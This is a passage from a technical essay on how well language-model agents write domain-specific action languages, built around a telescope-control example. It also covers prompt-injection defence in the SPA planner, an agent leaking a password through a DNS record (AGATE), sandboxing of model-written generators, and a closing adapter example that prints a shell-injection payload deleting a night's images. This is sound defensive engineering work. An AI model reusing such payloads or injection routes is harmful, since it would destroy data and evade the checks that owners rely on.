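With 90% accepted and 60% correct, a third of the programs that reach the telescope do the wrong thing.

For years, researchers had little basis for comparing languages this way. *A Survey on LLM-based Code Generation for Low-Resource and Domain-Specific Programming Languages* (Joel, Wu and Fard, 2024) reviewed 111 papers on DSLs and on languages with little public code. It found that training data was scarce and that several of these languages had no standard benchmark.

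### DSL-Bench

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested the same seven models on 18 languages in *DSL-Bench*. They sorted 13,045 research papers into 18 fields, from robotics to theorem proving, and picked one language for each field. Most tasks came from existing test sets, but the researchers built new ones for four languages. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no worked examples.

On average, 31.37% of the programs passed the syntax check and 11.64% passed the semantic check, so about 63% of the programs that passed the syntax check were wrong. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) found a similar gap for TLA+, a language for describing how concurrent systems behave. At most 26.6% of the specifications passed the syntax check, and 8.6% passed the tool that tests their meaning.

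The averages in DSL-Bench hide very large differences between languages:

| Language | Used for | Semantic check | Mean semantic pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDScript | Games | Runs the program against tests | 47.14% |
| Verilog | Digital hardware | Simulates the circuit | 42.40% |
| Behavior Tree XML | Robot behaviour | Inspects the tree's structure and data flow | 0.73% |
| Nextflow | Bioinformatics workflows | Inspects modules, data flow and control structure | 0% |
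| OpenQASM 3 | Quantum circuits | Checks the circuit | 0% |
| UFL | Equations in physics and engineering | Compares the equations' symbolic form | 0% |

The programs in OpenQASM 3 and UFL failed almost entirely at the syntax check. Many Nextflow and Behavior Tree programs passed it and then did the wrong thing.

Behavior trees are the closest of these to an action language. A tree combines a robot's actions with control nodes, such as "do these in order" or "try these until one works". The vocabulary is simple and the XML format is familiar, but models often used the wrong kind of control node or left one out. The check may have rejected some unusual trees that would have worked. Even so, the result suggests that rules for combining actions can cause more trouble than the actions themselves.

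To separate the influence of the language from that of the model, the researchers fitted this formula to the scores:

score = overall average + language effect + model effect + remainder

Differences between languages accounted for 76.99% of the variation in semantic pass rates, and differences between models for 7.86%. Leaving out the languages with the fewest tasks, or keeping only those whose programs the check could fully execute, hardly changed the split. The models also ranked differently from one language to the next, so a model's general reputation is a poor guide to how well it will write a particular DSL.

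But the design of the languages doesn't explain all of the 77%, because each language had its own tasks. The GDScript tasks came partly from a beginners' course, and those for the proof language Lean came partly from mathematics competitions. The 8% also depends on which models were tested, and the choice between them makes no difference in languages where they all score zero. All seven are open models, and five have 32 billion parameters or fewer. Zhou, Ye and colleagues ran no frontier model, citing cost and the difficulty of reproducing results from models that change.

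Stronger models do much better with UFL, one of the languages where the score was zero. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can solve equations with DOLFINx, a library whose users write the equations in UFL. A program passes if it runs, gives an accurate answer and finishes in time. DeepSeek V3.2, one of the two strongest models in DSL-Bench, passed 4.2% of the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 54.1%, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 47.8% and GPT-5.4 passed 46.0%. If DSL-Bench had included models as strong as these three, the model would probably have accounted for a much larger share of the variation.

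The researchers also compared the languages on four properties that might explain the scores:

- knowledge demand, meaning how many specialised terms and functions the programs use
- syntax familiarity, meaning how much the language looks like common ones
- harness complexity, meaning how much other software a program needs before it can run
- release year

Languages that required more specialised knowledge tended to have lower semantic pass rates. Knowledge demand had the strongest correlation of the four properties tested, at −0.508, but this is weak evidence because there were only 18 languages. The bootstrap interval runs from −0.770 to −0.006, and the result is not statistically significant after a strict correction for testing four properties. Syntax familiarity was a poor guide to semantic success. For instance, Verilog-A looks much like Verilog but describes analogue circuits, and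 models did far worse in it.

Better prompts raised semantic pass rates by only 2.42 percentage points on average, and lowered them in six languages. On five languages chosen for their difficulty, pass rates rose by 16.29 points when software first found relevant documentation and examples for the model, and the model then repaired its program using feedback from the evaluator. Retrieval alone added 8.02 points, and repair alone added 3.83. An agent at work might gain less, because its evaluator would have no approved answer to use.

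### FORM, with and without documentation

FORM is a language for simplifying the enormous algebraic expressions that arise in particle physics. It dates from 1984, but little FORM code is public. In *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, Chargeishvili (2026) tested open models with up to 756 billion parameters on FORM. Without documentation, every model scored zero on two of three sets of varied tasks, Instruct-100 and Tutorial-44, and none of their programs ran.

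The strongest models did better on the remaining set, Open-32. GLM-5.3 solved 7 of the 22 tasks that have a single right answer, GLM-5.2 solved 8 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash solved 9, so these models did know some FORM. Chargeishvili attributes the difference to Open-32 resembling ordinary symbolic programming, whereas the other two sets depend on habits peculiar to FORM.

Chargeishvili then added the first 6,000 characters of a syntax guide to each prompt. FORM checked each answer by subtracting it from the reference answer and testing whether anything was left, so a rearranged but equal expression still counted as correct.

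| Model | Instruct-100: ran | Instruct-100: correct | Tutorial-44: ran | Tutorial-44: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, with guide | 65.0% | 5.6% | 54.5% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.2, with guide | 55.0% | 5.6% | 31.8% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash, with guide | 48.0% | 3.4% | 25.0% | 14.6% |
| FORM-8B, without guide | 83.0% | 18.0% | 43.2% | 14.6% |

FORM-8B is a small model that Chargeishvili trained on 4,633 checked examples. The guide got many of the larger models' programs to run, but most of them still gave the wrong answer. The figures for correct answers on Instruct-100 are too low, though, because many of its instructions were incomplete. One asked for the coefficient of "a specific term" without naming the term. Models did far better on a fourth set, which fully specified all 664 computations. GLM-5.2 with the guide got 75.5% right, and FORM-8B got 97.7%.

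In one of its mistakes, FORM-8B wrote a program that ran but gave the wrong answer. The task was to add up powers of x in a loop. The program repeated a line that, in most languages, would add each new power to the running total. In FORM, the line starts the expression afresh unless the command `.sort` comes between the repetitions, so the program printed x⁵ instead of x + x² + x³ + x⁴ + x⁵.

The study has no results for proprietary models such as Claude, Gemini or those behind ChatGPT. The same person wrote the tests and trained FORM-8B, and Tutorial-44 is too small to rank the leading models.

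### Anka, a language made for models

Results for Anka, a small language for transforming tables of data, are much more encouraging. Al Mazrouei (2025), in *Anka*, designed it so that a model has few choices to make. Each operation has one form, each step has a name, and each result needs a name too:

```
STEP filter_large:
  FILTER orders WHERE amount > 1000 INTO large_orders
```

No model had seen Anka in training, so the prompt included a syntax guide of about 100 lines. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote ten programs for each task in Anka and ten in Python. A task counted as solved in a language if at least five of the ten programs gave the right output. The parser accepted 99.9% of the Anka programs. Claude solved 95.8% of the tasks in Anka and 91.2% in Python. On tasks with several steps, it solved 100% in Anka and 60% in Python, while GPT-4o-mini solved 86.7% in Anka and 60% in Python.

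The multi-step category has only ten tasks, so Claude's lead there comes from about four of them. If the languages were equally good, four tasks on which their results differed would all favour the same language one time in eight. Those ten tasks also account for the whole overall lead, since Python is slightly ahead on the other reported categories, at 95.7% to 95.2%. The benchmark also includes 20 tasks designed to trigger common errors, but the published scores exclude them.

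Anka also suited its tasks unusually well. Al Mazrouei designed both, and the language has ready-made operations for filtering, grouping and joining tables. In the category with the most complicated conditions, Python scored 100% and Anka 90%. Most of the failed Python programs reused a variable name and lost earlier data, or ran steps in the wrong order. Both models are small and date from 2024. A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, which would shrink Anka's advantage. The finding about the parser should change less with newer models, since a stronger model is unlikely to need a longer guide.

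### Results with stronger models

In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) had models describe planning problems in PDDL so that a separate program could search for a plan. Each model received the list of possible actions and an English description of the problem, and wrote the objects, the starting situation and the goal in PDDL. On simple problems such as stacking blocks, GPT-4.1-mini's PDDL matched the meaning of the reference in 27 to 84% of cases, depending on the test set and prompt. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, reached 93 to 100%. The English descriptions were structured much like PDDL, which made the task easier.

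PDDL 2.1 adds quantities and durations. At least 93% of the newer models' descriptions passed all the automatic checks, but only 7 to 25% reproduced the reference exactly. Requiring an exact match can reject valid descriptions, because one situation can have several, so the true success rate probably lies between these figures.

One of those automatic checks was a language model that judged whether the description fitted the English text. When Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 cases by hand, they agreed with the model's verdict in 13, barely better than chance. Chargeishvili had more success with a judge that scored specific requirements and was given a fact sheet about FORM. On tasks with a single right answer, FORM confirmed 36 of the 38 passes that the judge gave the three leading models.

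Writing simulation scripts remained difficult even for good models. Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, on scripts for LAMMPS, a program that simulates how atoms move. Their procedure converts each script to a standard form, parses it, runs it for ten steps and then has an expert check it against a list of physical conditions. The share of scripts that passed the parser rose from 74% to 91% in a year. But on the hardest prompt, in which a projectile strikes a piece of niobium, only 1 of 80 scripts was fully correct. *AgentScript-Eval* (2026) shows a similar gap for a business DSL. Up to 98% of programs compiled, but the best set-up earned only partial credit on 40 of 100 tasks.

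Models can do better than this on a difficult subject. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave 15 models 17 tasks in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. The models wrote ordinary Python, and each task spelled out the physics, the method and the layout of the data. The best model had a success rate of 87.1% on a single attempt.

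Hamdi and colleagues also measured consistency. Claude Opus 5 had a 90.6% chance of getting at least one of three attempts right, but only a 65.9% chance of getting all three right. The lower figure matters more to an observatory that runs similar jobs every night.

### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is the strength of the models. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.5 had very different success writing the same language for the same tasks. A low score from a small or old model is therefore little reason to reject a language. But the LAMMPS results suggest that stronger models won't remove every difficulty.

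The size of the language matters most for syntax. A 100-line guide was enough to teach Anka's 18 operations, but 6,000 characters can only introduce FORM. The observatory's three actions fit in a few lines, so a current model should rarely make a syntax error. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) describes how coding agents can also handle an unfamiliar language by writing a program that generates the code, but a confined agent has no general tool to run that program.

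Familiar syntax helps a model only if it keeps its usual meaning. Marinov and Li (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, gave open coding models explicit rules for a language and asked whether programs obeyed them. The models tended to rely on what they had learned in training, and did especially badly when the rules changed the meaning of familiar code. Models tested on DSL-Bench had a related problem with new versions of languages, often writing older forms of SysML and OpenQASM. At the observatory, a designer who made `point` take right ascension in degrees would invite errors, because astronomers usually give it in hours.

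A program's correctness can depend on domain knowledge that the task doesn't state. The Anka and finite element tasks stated nearly everything the model needed, but a LAMMPS script depends on many physical choices that the language leaves to its user. Simplifying the code around those choices may not help much. In *PDEAgent-Bench*, giving Gemini 3.1 Pro a ready-made program with gaps for the mathematical decisions raised its pass rate only from 54.1% to 56.3%.

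A designer can move some of this knowledge into the language, as Lisha and Tsarfaty did with their drawing library. The observatory's interpreter already waits for the mount and checks the Sun, so the model doesn't have to. But if an astronomer asks it to "get a good picture of M101", the model still has to choose the exposure time. The designer could add an action that chooses it from the target's brightness, or require the astronomer to state it.

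### A test before committing

A developer can run the following test with a parser, a rule checker and simulated adapters. For a language as small as the observatory's, it should take a few days.

1. Collect about 60 real requests from the people who will use the agent, in their own words. Include some that the language should refuse, such as a target near the Sun, and some that it can't express.
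2. Have a person write down the expected actions for each request. A model that writes both the program and the test may repeat its mistake. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 failed attempts in which agents had checked their own code, and in 28.5% the tests shared an error with the program.
3. Give the agent's actual model the guide it will have in use, and run each request five times. Record the share of programs that the parser accepts, the share that are correct, and the share of requests that succeed all five times.
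4. Run the same requests with the main alternative, such as a restricted form of Python with the same three functions. Give both versions equally good documentation.
5. Read the programs that were accepted but wrong. Rewrite unclear documentation, rename misleading actions, and move missing knowledge into the interpreter. Then test again with requests that played no part in the changes.
6. Convert the remaining errors into time. At 5,000 tasks a year and 10 minutes per repair, each percentage point of wrong programs costs about one working day a year. If the language loses more time this way than it saves on review, only the accidents it prevents can justify it.

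Sixty requests can reveal a serious problem but can't prove that a language is reliable. Even if all of them succeed, the true failure rate could still be about 5%, or 250 failed tasks a year.

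## Helping a model write an unfamiliar language

If a trial shows that the model gets too many programs wrong, the developer can try several remedies before giving up on the language. They range from an afternoon's work to weeks of work by people who know the domain.

### Documentation and examples

Anka showed that a model can use a language it never saw in training if its input describes the language. For the observatory, one page could cover the three actions, their units, a few correct programs and some likely mistakes. Writing the page takes a few hours.

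Microsoft's *AI Coding Agents and Domain-Specific Languages* (2025) recommends three to five commented examples, because fewer give too little context and more add noise. It also recommends keeping each constraint next to the feature it limits, since software that retrieves documentation in pieces could otherwise fetch the feature without the constraint. The developer still needs a checker, because models given the grammar file in Microsoft's DSL-Copilot project produced answers in the right overall form but still invented constructs.

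*AgentScript-Eval* measures how much examples help models write AgentScript, the language in which Salesforce's customers define chatbots. A program lists the topics a chatbot may discuss, the actions it may take and the rules it must follow. Of the 100 tasks, 30 involve writing a new program, 40 repairing a broken one and 30 improving a working one. Each program that compiles then runs as a chatbot in scripted conversations, with simulated business systems behind it. It must pass all of the task's test cases, typically five.

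With one attempt and no help, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result at 25%, and none of the five models solved any of the 30 writing tasks. The writing tasks were probably harder because the prompt contained no AgentScript syntax and the language is absent from public code, while repair and improvement tasks include a program to imitate.

Two examples in the prompt raised the share of Opus's programs that compiled from 38% to 60%, and it solved three writing tasks. But its overall score fell to 21%, because it did worse on repairs and improvements. Opus seems to have learned the syntax from the examples, but not how programs behave. AgentScript has settings with ordinary English names that change what a chatbot does. For instance, setting `require_user_confirmation` on a harmless lookup makes the chatbot stop to ask permission. The language also matches an action's outputs to variables by position,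 so a program that puts two of them in the wrong order still compiles. A designer can make that mistake less likely by requiring a name for every value.

### A familiar carrier

A designer can remove most of the syntax problem by using a format that models already write well. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, did this for a system that protects agents from malicious instructions in emails and web pages. The model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. Ordinary software then checks how information would flow through the plan, and an interpreter carries it out exactly as written. Plans are in JSON, so a plan to point the telescope might read:

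```json
{"steps": [
  {"type": "tool", "tool_name": "point",
   "inputs": {"ra_hours": 14.05, "dec_degrees": 54.35},
   "output": "position",
   "intent": "Aim at M101",
   "output_semantics": "Where the telescope is pointing"}
]}
```

This is much longer than `point 14.05h +54.35d`, but it names every value and its unit.

The plan language has six kinds of step. A plan can call a tool, retrieve a stored result, have an isolated model interpret some text, show something to the user, choose between two branches, or loop over a list. Girrens and Wang left out arithmetic, text templates, and the words "and" and "or" in conditions, so a plan that needs "and" puts one condition inside another. A plan can set each variable only once, and a variable created inside a branch or loop doesn't exist outside it.

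These limits let the checker trace every value back to its source by reading the plan. They also leave the model fewer ways to write the same thing, which was the idea behind Anka. But they rule out some useful programs. An astronomer who wants to shift the telescope slightly after every five exposures can't calculate the new coordinates in such a plan, so the designer would have to add a `shift` action.

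The planner's prompt contains the full rules and three worked examples, and the model gets a single attempt. Girrens and Wang tested GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, on 97 office, travel and banking tasks. With the information-flow check off, the familiar format got about 81% of runs as far as executing the plan, but many plans were incomplete or wrong, and only 53% of tasks succeeded. Turning the check on cut the success rate to 29%, mainly because it rejected plans that passed untrusted data to sensitive tools.

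A Python library is just as familiar to a model as JSON and makes for shorter programs, though it still needs a restricted interpreter.

### Restricting output to the grammar

A model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it knows, and software picks one. Grammar-restricted output, also called constrained decoding, changes the choice. Before each pick, a parser works out which tokens could still lead to a valid program, and the software rules out the rest. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the restricted probability is

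q(t) = p(t) ÷ (sum of p(u) over all permitted tokens u)

for a permitted token and zero for any other. Suppose that after `focus` the model gives `expose` 60%, `wait` 30% and `point` 10%. The observatory's grammar has no `wait`, so `expose` rises to 86% and `point` to 14%. The developer needs little besides the grammar, which the interpreter's parser already uses.

Chen, Hernández López and Babikian tried this in *Projectional Decoding* (2026), using a small language for answering questions about a scene of objects. They also tested a version that enforced semantic rules, such as requiring `And` to have exactly two inputs.

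| Model | Valid syntax, unrestricted | Correct, unrestricted | Correct, grammar enforced | Correct, grammar and rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 9.0% | 2.3% | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.7% | 38.7% | 37.3% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 83.3% | 37.7% | 36.7% | 37.3% |

Enforcing the grammar made every program's syntax valid, but only the smallest model gave more correct answers. For the other two, programs with repaired syntax were mostly still wrong.

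Restriction can also do harm. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested a checker that enforces the syntax and types of TypeScript, a popular web language, but supports only part of the language. When a model starts to call a function before defining it, which TypeScript allows, the checker blocks the call. The model then has to continue with text to which it assigns a low probability, and sometimes it keeps generating until it runs out of time. At the lowest randomness setting, Qwen2.5-32B solved 82.3% of one set of problems without the restriction and 72.3% with it. In a separate experiment that enforced only syntax, a checker that accepted the whole language improved results by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. Incomplete checkers reduced correctness by as much as 97%.

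A small action language has an advantage here because its designer can use one complete grammar both to restrict the model's output and to parse it. Quality can still drop when the grammar conflicts with how the model usually writes. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) reduced that problem by training small models to work within a grammar, which raised scores by 9.8 points on average. The three tasks involved ordinary language and labels, so the gain may not carry over to programs.

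This method can't enforce the Sun rule. *AGDecode* (2026) points out that restricting syntax can't enforce requirements that depend on context or meaning, and the Sun's position depends on the date. Checking the rule at every token might backfire. If an astronomer asked for Antares in December, the software would block the digits of its true position, and the model might write the nearest allowed coordinates instead. The telescope would then photograph the wrong patch of sky all night. An error message that explains the problem is more useful.

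Many developers can't use the method with their own grammar, because it requires access to the model's token probabilities. Chen and colleagues left out closed models for this reason, and *Text2Model* (2026) recommends checking the grammar after a closed model finishes writing. JSON is a partial exception, because OpenAI's interface can restrict a reply to a given JSON Schema. Girrens and Wang use such a restriction for the isolated model that interprets text. Even when the output is restricted, the interpreter has to parse every program itself, since confinement can't depend on how the text was produced.

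### Letting the model compile and repair

In a compile-and-repair loop, the model runs its program through the checker, reads the errors and revises. *AgentScript-Eval* gave Claude Opus 4.8 such a loop, with and without guides to the language:

| Help given to Opus 4.8 | Compiled | Passed every test case | Writing tasks solved, of 30 | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no help | 38% | 25% | 0 | 9,900 |
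| One attempt, two examples | 60% | 21% | 3 | 14,400 |
| Loop, no guides | 64% | 33% | 5 | 835,000 |
| Loop, three guides as plain documents | 89% | 28% | 2 | 480,000 |
| Loop, 40 guides in a plugin | 86% | 14% | 4 | 389,000 |
| Loop, same plugin with one guide rewritten | 98% | 37% | 3 | 440,000 |

The rewritten guide explains how to write an AgentScript program. Its main page shrank from 830 lines to 461, and the details moved into separate files that the model could open when it needed them. The total length of those files hardly changed. This edit raised the score from 14% to 37%. The gain came from repairs, which rose from 15% to 45%, and improvements, which rose from 13% to 53%, while the number of writing tasks solved fell from four to three. Claude Sonnet 5 gained less from the edit, going from 16% to 23%, and did better with the plain documents, at 27%, so a guide that suits one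 model may not suit another.

Even in the best set-up, 61 of the 98 programs that compiled failed at least one test case. The agent could run those test cases while it worked, which an observatory's agent couldn't do for a new request. But an AgentScript program defines a whole chatbot, which is far harder to write than a three-line program for a telescope. Models newer than Opus 4.8 exist and would probably score higher.

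The loop is expensive to run. At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, a single attempt costs about 10 cents, while the loop without guides costs $8.35. For 5,000 tasks, the yearly cost would be about $500 for single attempts and nearly $42,000 for the loop. The rewritten guide would cut the loop's cost by almost half, so a good guide is worth several days of work.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, had more success with Cangjie, a general-purpose language that Huawei released in June 2024. Their agent could browse the official documentation, search it by meaning, look up a type, run pieces of code and try its solution on public test cases. It had up to 15 turns per problem, and hidden tests decided the score. These are the results on 155 short programming problems:

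| Help given | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-Max | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 7.7% | 3.2% |
| One search of the documentation | 59.4% | 46.5% | 40.0% |
| Up to five searches | 65.8% | 52.9% | 47.1% |
| Documentation tools and running code | 81.9% | 73.6% | 63.2% |

When Shen and colleagues took away the ability to run code, Qwen3-Max fell to 53.6%, barely better than with repeated searches. It fell to the same score when it could run code but not search by meaning. A developer who wants this kind of gain therefore must supply well-organised documentation and a place to run drafts. At the observatory, running a draft would move the telescope, so the loop needs simulated adapters. The developer may already have them, because the trial described earlier needs them too.

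Girrens and Wang deliberately give the model no second attempt. They argue that if the model received the checker's verdicts, it could keep revising an unsafe plan until the checker accepted it. This matters most when an attacker's text has reached the model. Extra attempts do no harm if the checker accepts only safe plans, but if it has a gap, each one is another chance for an unsafe plan to pass. An observatory could reasonably allow a few attempts to repair syntax errors, and stop for human review after a second violation of the Sun rule.

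### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the new language, so the knowledge ends up in the model's weights instead of its input. To save memory, developers usually leave the original weights alone and train a small addition. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the fine-tuned model uses

W + sBA

where s is a fixed scale, and B and A are two thin matrices. For a square W with 4,096 rows and a thickness of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

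*Leveraging LLMs for Multi-File DSL Code Generation* (Chand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at BMW's financial services business. BMW uses its own DSL to describe finance products for each regional market, and a generator turns the descriptions into Java and TypeScript. A request such as adding an attribute to a product can require matching edits in several files. The researchers put a whole project into one JSON document, with file paths as keys, and had two models, each with about 7 billion parameters, return the complete updated project. They tested 105 requests and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected project exactly.

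| Model | Request only | With grammar summary and one example | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7.6% | 17.1% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 37.1% | 44.8% | 65.7% |

Exact matching may reject some answers that would have worked. BMW's generator accepted 18 of 20 outputs sampled from the fine-tuned DeepSeek model. The other two each needed a one-line correction, one for using an attribute type that doesn't exist and the other for adding an attribute where the rules forbid it. Four developers who use the language daily rated the outputs 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness. Their estimates of the time saved on a new market ranged from 5–10% for a large market to as much as 80% if the tool covered everything.

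The training needed only one modest cloud machine. The examples took more work, because the team wrote all 774 by hand with people who knew the language. If each took 15 minutes, the set would have taken 24 working days, nearly as long as building the whole language without AI help in the earlier cost example. When the language changes, someone has to correct the examples and retrain the model. The team would also have to retrain if it switched to a better model.

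The BMW trial didn't compare its small models with a frontier model that had good documentation and a repair loop. The Cangjie results suggest that the frontier model might do better. An earlier fine-tuned model with 6.7 billion parameters scored 34.8% on the same problems, less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored with no help. Fine-tuning makes more sense for an owner who has to run a small model on local machines, or who has so many tasks that long prompts and loops would cost more than the training.

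### Programs that write the program

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, by Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, describes a remedy that strong agents found on their own. The researchers gave six coding agents 80 short problems in each of four deliberately awkward languages. In Brainfuck, eight one-character commands move a pointer along a tape and change the number beneath it. In Befunge-98, commands sit on a grid and execution can turn in any direction.

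Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. The fourth problem was to add two whole numbers, and Opus's handwritten 1,884-character program failed. Opus then wrote a small Python library that tracked the pointer and generated Brainfuck code. The resulting 24,500-character program passed, and Opus kept using the library for later problems.

Opus solved 64 of the 80 Brainfuck problems this way. When Sharma and colleagues made it write Brainfuck directly, it solved 27, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 79 to 29. They enforced this by removing the agents' shell, so part of the drop may come from losing the shell's other uses. Python wasn't essential, since Opus solved 63 problems with JavaScript and 55 with Rust.

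The researchers then tried to pass the method on to weaker agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 problems when given written advice, but solved 64 when given a library of general helper functions that contained no solved problems. GPT-5.4 mini solved 5 problems without help, 8 with the advice, and 53 with the library. Claude Haiku 4.5 never solved more than 7. This suggests that a few tested functions for producing programs may help a mid-range model more than another page of instructions.

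An action language should be far easier to write than Brainfuck, so a model won't need a generator for most tasks. It becomes useful when a program is long and repetitive. This Python code writes a program that photographs 50 neighbouring fields around M101:

```python
for row in range(5):
    for column in range(10):
        print(f"point {14.00 + 0.01*column:.2f}h +{54.15 + 0.1*row:.2f}d")
        print("focus")
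        print("expose 300s x1")
```

The observatory's language has no loops or arithmetic, but with a generator it doesn't need them for this job. The interpreter receives 150 plain lines and can check all 50 positions against the Sun before anything moves, which it couldn't always do if the language had its own loops and conditions. However, a generator can't react to events such as clouds because it finishes before observing starts.

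Every program the interpreter accepts is confined, whoever or whatever wrote it, so this still holds when the model uses a generator written in the general-purpose language that the action language was meant to replace. A Brainfuck-style generator can't add an action to the observatory's grammar, and its output has to pass the same parser and Sun rule as a program the model wrote directly.

If the Python generator runs on the observatory's computer with network access, it could skip the action language and send coordinates straight to the mount. It has to run with no network access, no credentials and no files except its own temporary ones. It should also have limits on time and memory, and the text it prints should be its only way of affecting anything else. Monty comes close to this if the developer gives it no functions to call. Girrens and Wang treat model-written code in a similar way.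 In one version of their system, a model writes small Python functions that convert data between formats, and these run in a restricted interpreter with a fixed list of permitted names.

A generator with a few lines of Python can print a million actions, so the interpreter needs a limit on program length. A reviewer also takes longer to read 150 lines than three. Reading the Python is quicker, but the printed program moves the telescope, so the reviewer should at least see a summary made from that program, such as a map of the 50 positions. Long generated programs could easily cancel the saving of two minutes of review per task in the earlier cost example.

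## What the adapter is trusted to do

The interpreter applies the same checks to every program, but it calls an adapter to move the telescope. If the adapter does something other than what the interpreter approved, the checks don't prevent it.

### Three conditions behind the guarantee

Confinement requires that E(p) ⊆ S, so that whatever program p the agent writes, its effects stay in the permitted set S. To find out what this depends on, give each action a contract. For an action a with arguments x, let C(a, x) be the set of effects that its adapter may cause. The contract for `point` permits one movement, which ends at the requested coordinates and stays at least 30 degrees from the Sun on the way. The guarantee holds if three conditions do:

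1. The interpreter causes effects only by calling adapters, and only with arguments and in an order that the rule check has approved.
2. When the adapter for a runs with approved arguments x, every effect it causes is in C(a, x).
3. For every sequence of calls that the rule check approves, the effects that the contracts permit, taken together, lie in S.

The first condition ensures that every effect of a program comes from an approved call. The second ensures that the effect is within the call's contract, and the third that it is in S. If a rule concerns order or totals, such as one refund per customer, S must be a set of permitted sequences of effects instead of single effects.

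The second condition doesn't depend on a program's text, so one adapter that breaks its contract voids the guarantee for every program that uses it. A fault in `point` would affect almost everything the observatory does. Many of those programs might still run harmlessly, but a reviewer couldn't tell which ones by reading them. Programs that don't use the faulty adapter are safe only if they don't rely on anything it leaves behind, such as a wrong position stored in the mount.

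The third condition can fail even when every adapter works. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that follows maintenance instructions to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a DNS record, part of the internet's public address book. The value is the server's password for a web service, and whoever controls the domain can now read it. Reading the file and updating the record are both permitted, and each adapter carries out its action correctly.

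Permissions can also interact in unintended ways. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives an example in which a task may delete object A once and object B once. The system searches its permissions in order, starting with the one for B. If someone widens that permission to cover either object, the agent can delete A twice, once under each permission. The change also stops the agent from deleting A and then B, which is legitimate, because deleting A now uses up the widened permission and leaves none for B.

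Software can prove that a program makes calls in a required order. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a language in which a developer can require an approval request before any change to a code repository. The compiler proves that a program obeys the rule, rejects the program, or leaves uncertain paths for a monitor to check as the program runs. The rule applies to the operations that a program requests, so if the code behind an operation called `Repo.read` also wrote a file, the record would still show only a read.

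None of the three conditions involves the model. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that can act on the outside world only through their tools. An owner can then switch models without a new argument about each tool's effects. That argument still depends on the tool, its input, the host computer and any external services, so replacing an adapter requires a new argument.

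### A fault in the coordinates

At the June solstice, the Sun's right ascension is 90 degrees and its declination is 23.4 degrees. Suppose an agent writes:

```
point 10.00h +23.00d
```

The interpreter converts 10 hours to 150 degrees, at 15 degrees per hour, and calculates that the target is about 55 degrees from the Sun. The rule requires at least 30, so the program passes. The interpreter then gives the adapter the number it checked, 150. The mount's driver takes hours, so the adapter should divide by 15, but its author left out the division.

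Right ascension runs from 0 to 24 hours, and a strict driver would reject 150. Suppose that this one wraps the number around instead, as code for angles often does:

150 − 6 × 24 = 6 hours

Six hours is 90 degrees. The telescope turns to a point 0.4 degrees from the centre of the Sun, close enough to ruin the camera.

The parser, the rule check and the driver all worked as their designers intended. A schema for the adapter's input wouldn't have caught the fault, because 150 is a valid value in degrees. At declination 23 on that day, the same fault would place roughly one in five approved targets within 30 degrees of the Sun.

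At night, the observatory's staff would probably notice the fault quickly, because nearly every picture would show the wrong stars. A fault that affects only a few inputs could go unnoticed for much longer. For example, some mounts take declination as separate degrees and minutes, and careless code loses the minus sign of −0° 30′ because zero has no sign. An adapter with this bug would work everywhere except in a strip of sky one degree wide.

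### Other ways to break a contract

Mismatched units are one case of a wider problem, in which the adapter and the code beneath it interpret the same data differently. Star catalogues usually give positions for the year 2000, while many mounts need positions for the current date. By 2026 the difference could be about a third of a degree, which matters little for the Sun rule but can spoil a picture. Menzo and colleagues warn that scientific operations from different groups may use different units, reference frames or approximations, and that an agent combining them may not notice. They suggest giving each operation a machine-readable description of what it requires and what its results guarantee, so that software can check one operation's guarantees against the next one's requirements. They knew of no shared system of this kind for agents in particle physics.

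An operation's name can mislead an adapter's author too. Tan and colleagues cite a user's complaint that the coding assistant aider modified files when run with an option for showing proposed changes. When the user added the dry-run option, which should have prevented this, aider listed no changes at all. An adapter for a read-only review action could easily have relied on the first option.

Free text causes trouble when an adapter passes it to something that treats text as instructions. Suppose the observatory adds a `note` action for comments on the weather, with this adapter:

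```python
def note(text):
    os.system("echo '" + text + "' >> night.log")
```

One careless line in the adapter gives every program in the language access to a shell. The grammar accepts any text in quotation marks, so if the agent writes the comment `clear'; rm -r /data/images/tonight; echo '`, the shell ends the comment at the first quotation mark and then deletes the night's images.

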